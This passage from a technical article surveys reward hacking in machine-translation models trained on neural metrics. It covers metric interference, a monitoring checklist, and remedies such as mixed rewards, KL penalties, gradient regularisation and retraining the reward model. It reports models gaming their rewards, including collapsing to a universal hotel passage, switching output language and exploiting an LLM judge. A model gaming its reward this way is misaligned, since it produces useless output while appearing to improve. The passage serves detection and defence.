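A developer who trains on COMET cannot trust COMET to evaluate the result, and another neural metric may not be much better. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They studied it without reinforcement learning, mainly through minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a program samples several translations and picks the one a metric rates as most similar to the others. The table shows English–Chinese scores for a 7-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding and with selection from 20 candidates.

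| Choice of output | chrF | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 |
| COMET picks | 39.75 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT picks | 38.91 | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the output selected with it. COMETKiwi scores also rose both times, although COMETKiwi wasn't used for selection, while chrF fell by about four points. A COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule doesn't hold once COMET has been used to select the output.

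At the sentence level, COMET and chrF still agreed in about 63% of cases on whether a translation had improved. In roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell, which is where the distortion arises. Choosing translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores too, though less. Neural metrics often share training data and architectures, so they can share errors. The distortion also appeared when scores were compared with human ratings.

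Interference was milder when the metric was used only to select training data. Models trained on data selected with COMETKiwi scored better on every metric, including BLEU, than models trained on random data. But each metric tended to favour the model whose training data had been selected with that metric or a closely related one, which made it hard to tell which filter was best.

Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences the model's parameters than when it picks the final output. Long training could reverse this, because reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how far it can shift the distribution, while picking one of 20 samples can shift it by a KL divergence of at most $\log 20 \approx 3$.

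They also propose a correction, MINTADJUST. It learns to predict the compromised metric's scores from several other metrics, using translations from models that the compromised metric never influenced, then uses its predictions in place of that metric's scores. On WMT 2024 data, it ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It still depends on the other metrics being sound, and Yan and colleagues note that their own method can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

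### A monitoring routine

A developer can catch most of these failures by generating outputs for a fixed set of a few hundred held-out inputs before training and then several times per epoch. The decoding method should be the same one the finished system will use.

1. **Score the outputs with an unrelated metric.** If the reward is neural, chrF or spBLEU against references is a good choice. Without references, a large language model from a different family can grade the outputs. The metric should not share a pretrained model or training data with the reward.
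2. **Check the language** of every output, and look for foreign segments inside it. If the reward includes a language identifier, the check should use another one.
3. **Compare lengths** with the references or with the starting model's outputs, separately for each language pair, because padding in one pair and omissions in another can cancel in an average.
4. **Measure copying** as the share of each output's word sequences that also occur in the source. Names and numbers make some copying legitimate, so the starting model's figure is the benchmark.
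5. **Look for repeated outputs.** Yan and colleagues used the entropy of sentence frequencies. For 3,003 different sentences, its maximum is $\log_2 3003 = 11.55$ bits, and the reference translations reached it. The BLEURT-trained model scored 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences.
6. **Score mismatched pairs.** The program can give the metric each output with the source and reference of a different input. Scores should drop sharply. If they stay high, the model has found something close to a universal output.
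7. **Read the outputs.** A person who knows both languages should read a random sample, plus those whose reward has risen most while the unrelated metric fell. Comparing old and new versions without knowing which is which reduces wishful thinking.
8. **Plot the reward and the unrelated metric against KL** from the starting model. This puts runs with different learning rates or gradient estimators on the same axis.

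On a plot of the reward and an unrelated metric, both curves usually rise at first if the reward is any good. Exploitation may have begun where the unrelated metric turns down while the reward keeps rising, and careful reading of the outputs is most useful there.

### Which remedies work

Gehrmann considers a reward model that nobody can exploit probably impossible. The available remedies reduce the damage or delay it.

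#### Mixed rewards

Yan and colleagues prevented the BLEURT collapse either by adding a cross-entropy loss on the references or by combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. In both cases, the repeated sentences disappeared and entropy returned to 11.55. With 40% to 60% of the weight on the cross-entropy loss, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

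Combining metrics works when they have different weaknesses. BLEURT gives the hotel passage a high score, but BERTScore gives it a low one because few of its words match the reference. Combining two quality-estimation metrics that both ignore the output language would not stop a model from writing in the wrong language. For a known fault, a direct rule such as WALAR's language check is more dependable than another learned score.

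#### KL penalties

A KL penalty works well against texts that are very improbable under the initial model, but not against exploits that the model already produces occasionally. The WALAR experiments included a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, but in the run with quality estimation alone, the share of output in the wrong language still rose from 7.67% to 92%. Such an increase can occur with a KL divergence as low as 2.1, which results in a penalty of only 0.021 points on a 25-point reward scale.

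A much stronger penalty might not have been enough. If outputs in the wrong language scored one point higher on average, their share would still rise to about 38% with $\beta = 0.5$, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Such a penalty would also limit real improvements just as much. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that KL penalties slow training, and that some recent language models have been trained without them on tasks with rule-based rewards.

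#### Early stopping

Stopping early takes no extra computation, but it only helps if the developer chooses the checkpoint by a measure other than the reward. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score, which produced text about hotels. Before the collapse, the same run had improved on COMET and UniTE but lost some BLEU and BERTScore. BERTTune's scores also peaked early, within two epochs. Because good and bad changes can happen together, early stopping often gives up part of the possible gain.

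#### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change in the output makes a large difference to the score. They therefore penalise the size of the gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. The method approximates it by taking a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient, computing the gradient again there, and dividing the difference between the two gradients by $\epsilon$. This requires a second gradient computation per update.

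In one experiment, a small model was trained on school mathematics, with a language model judging its answers. The small model's gradient grew suddenly just as it began to exploit the judge, and its real accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented this. Across Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with preference rewards and mathematics, the penalty did better than a KL penalty. They also found that resetting the KL penalty's reference model during training leads to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate.

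They did not test translation metrics. Their theory assumes continuous outputs and, as they acknowledge, does not rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A universal translation may lie in such a region. Once a model writes the hotel passage for every input, all its samples score about the same, so the policy gradient is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. The size of the gradient is still worth plotting, because a sudden increase could be an early warning.

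#### Retraining the metric

If a metric fails because it wasn't trained on the kind of text the generator learns to produce, a developer can add that text to the metric's training data. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese–English video subtitles. It first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward model chose correctly 99.5% of the time. But when the Qwen model was trained on this reward, its translations began to include content that was not in the source. The reward kept improving, while the gap between Qwen's translations and GPT-4o's, according to GPT-4o's grades, narrowed at first and then widened. The two sources may have been easy to tell apart by style, in which case the 99.5% accuracy is little evidence that the reward model could judge quality.

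RIVAL trains the translator and the reward model in turn. After each round of GRPO, it collects translations from the current translator and retrains the reward model to score GPT-4o's versions higher. It keeps some older translations in the data so that the reward model still penalizes earlier faults. On WMT data, Li and colleagues tested a second version that also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. The table shows GPT-4o's average grade out of 5 and COMETKiwi for subtitles, and BLEU and COMETKiwi for WMT English–Chinese.

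| Round | Subtitles | WMT, preferences only | WMT, with predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 / 64.03 | 31.50 / 65.41 | 31.50 / 65.41 |
| First | 3.26 / 65.22 | 33.34 / 69.64 | 34.76 / 69.12 |
| Second | 3.68 / 66.27 | 31.74 / 70.83 | 38.62 / 69.72 |
| Third | 3.53 / 66.49 | 30.14 / 71.91 | 39.39 / 72.60 |

One retraining greatly improved subtitle translation, taking the model past the 3.46 reached by supervised training on GPT-4o's translations. After a second retraining, GPT-4o's grade fell while COMETKiwi kept rising, so retraining had not removed the problem. On WMT, using preferences alone also lowered BLEU from round to round. Predicting BLEU reversed this, and both scores rose together.

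GPT-4o wrote the stronger subtitle translations and also graded the results, so translations may have scored well partly because they imitated its style. The method also requires a good supply of stronger translations and a lot of computation, because in every round Li and colleagues retrained a reward model with 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the translator had.
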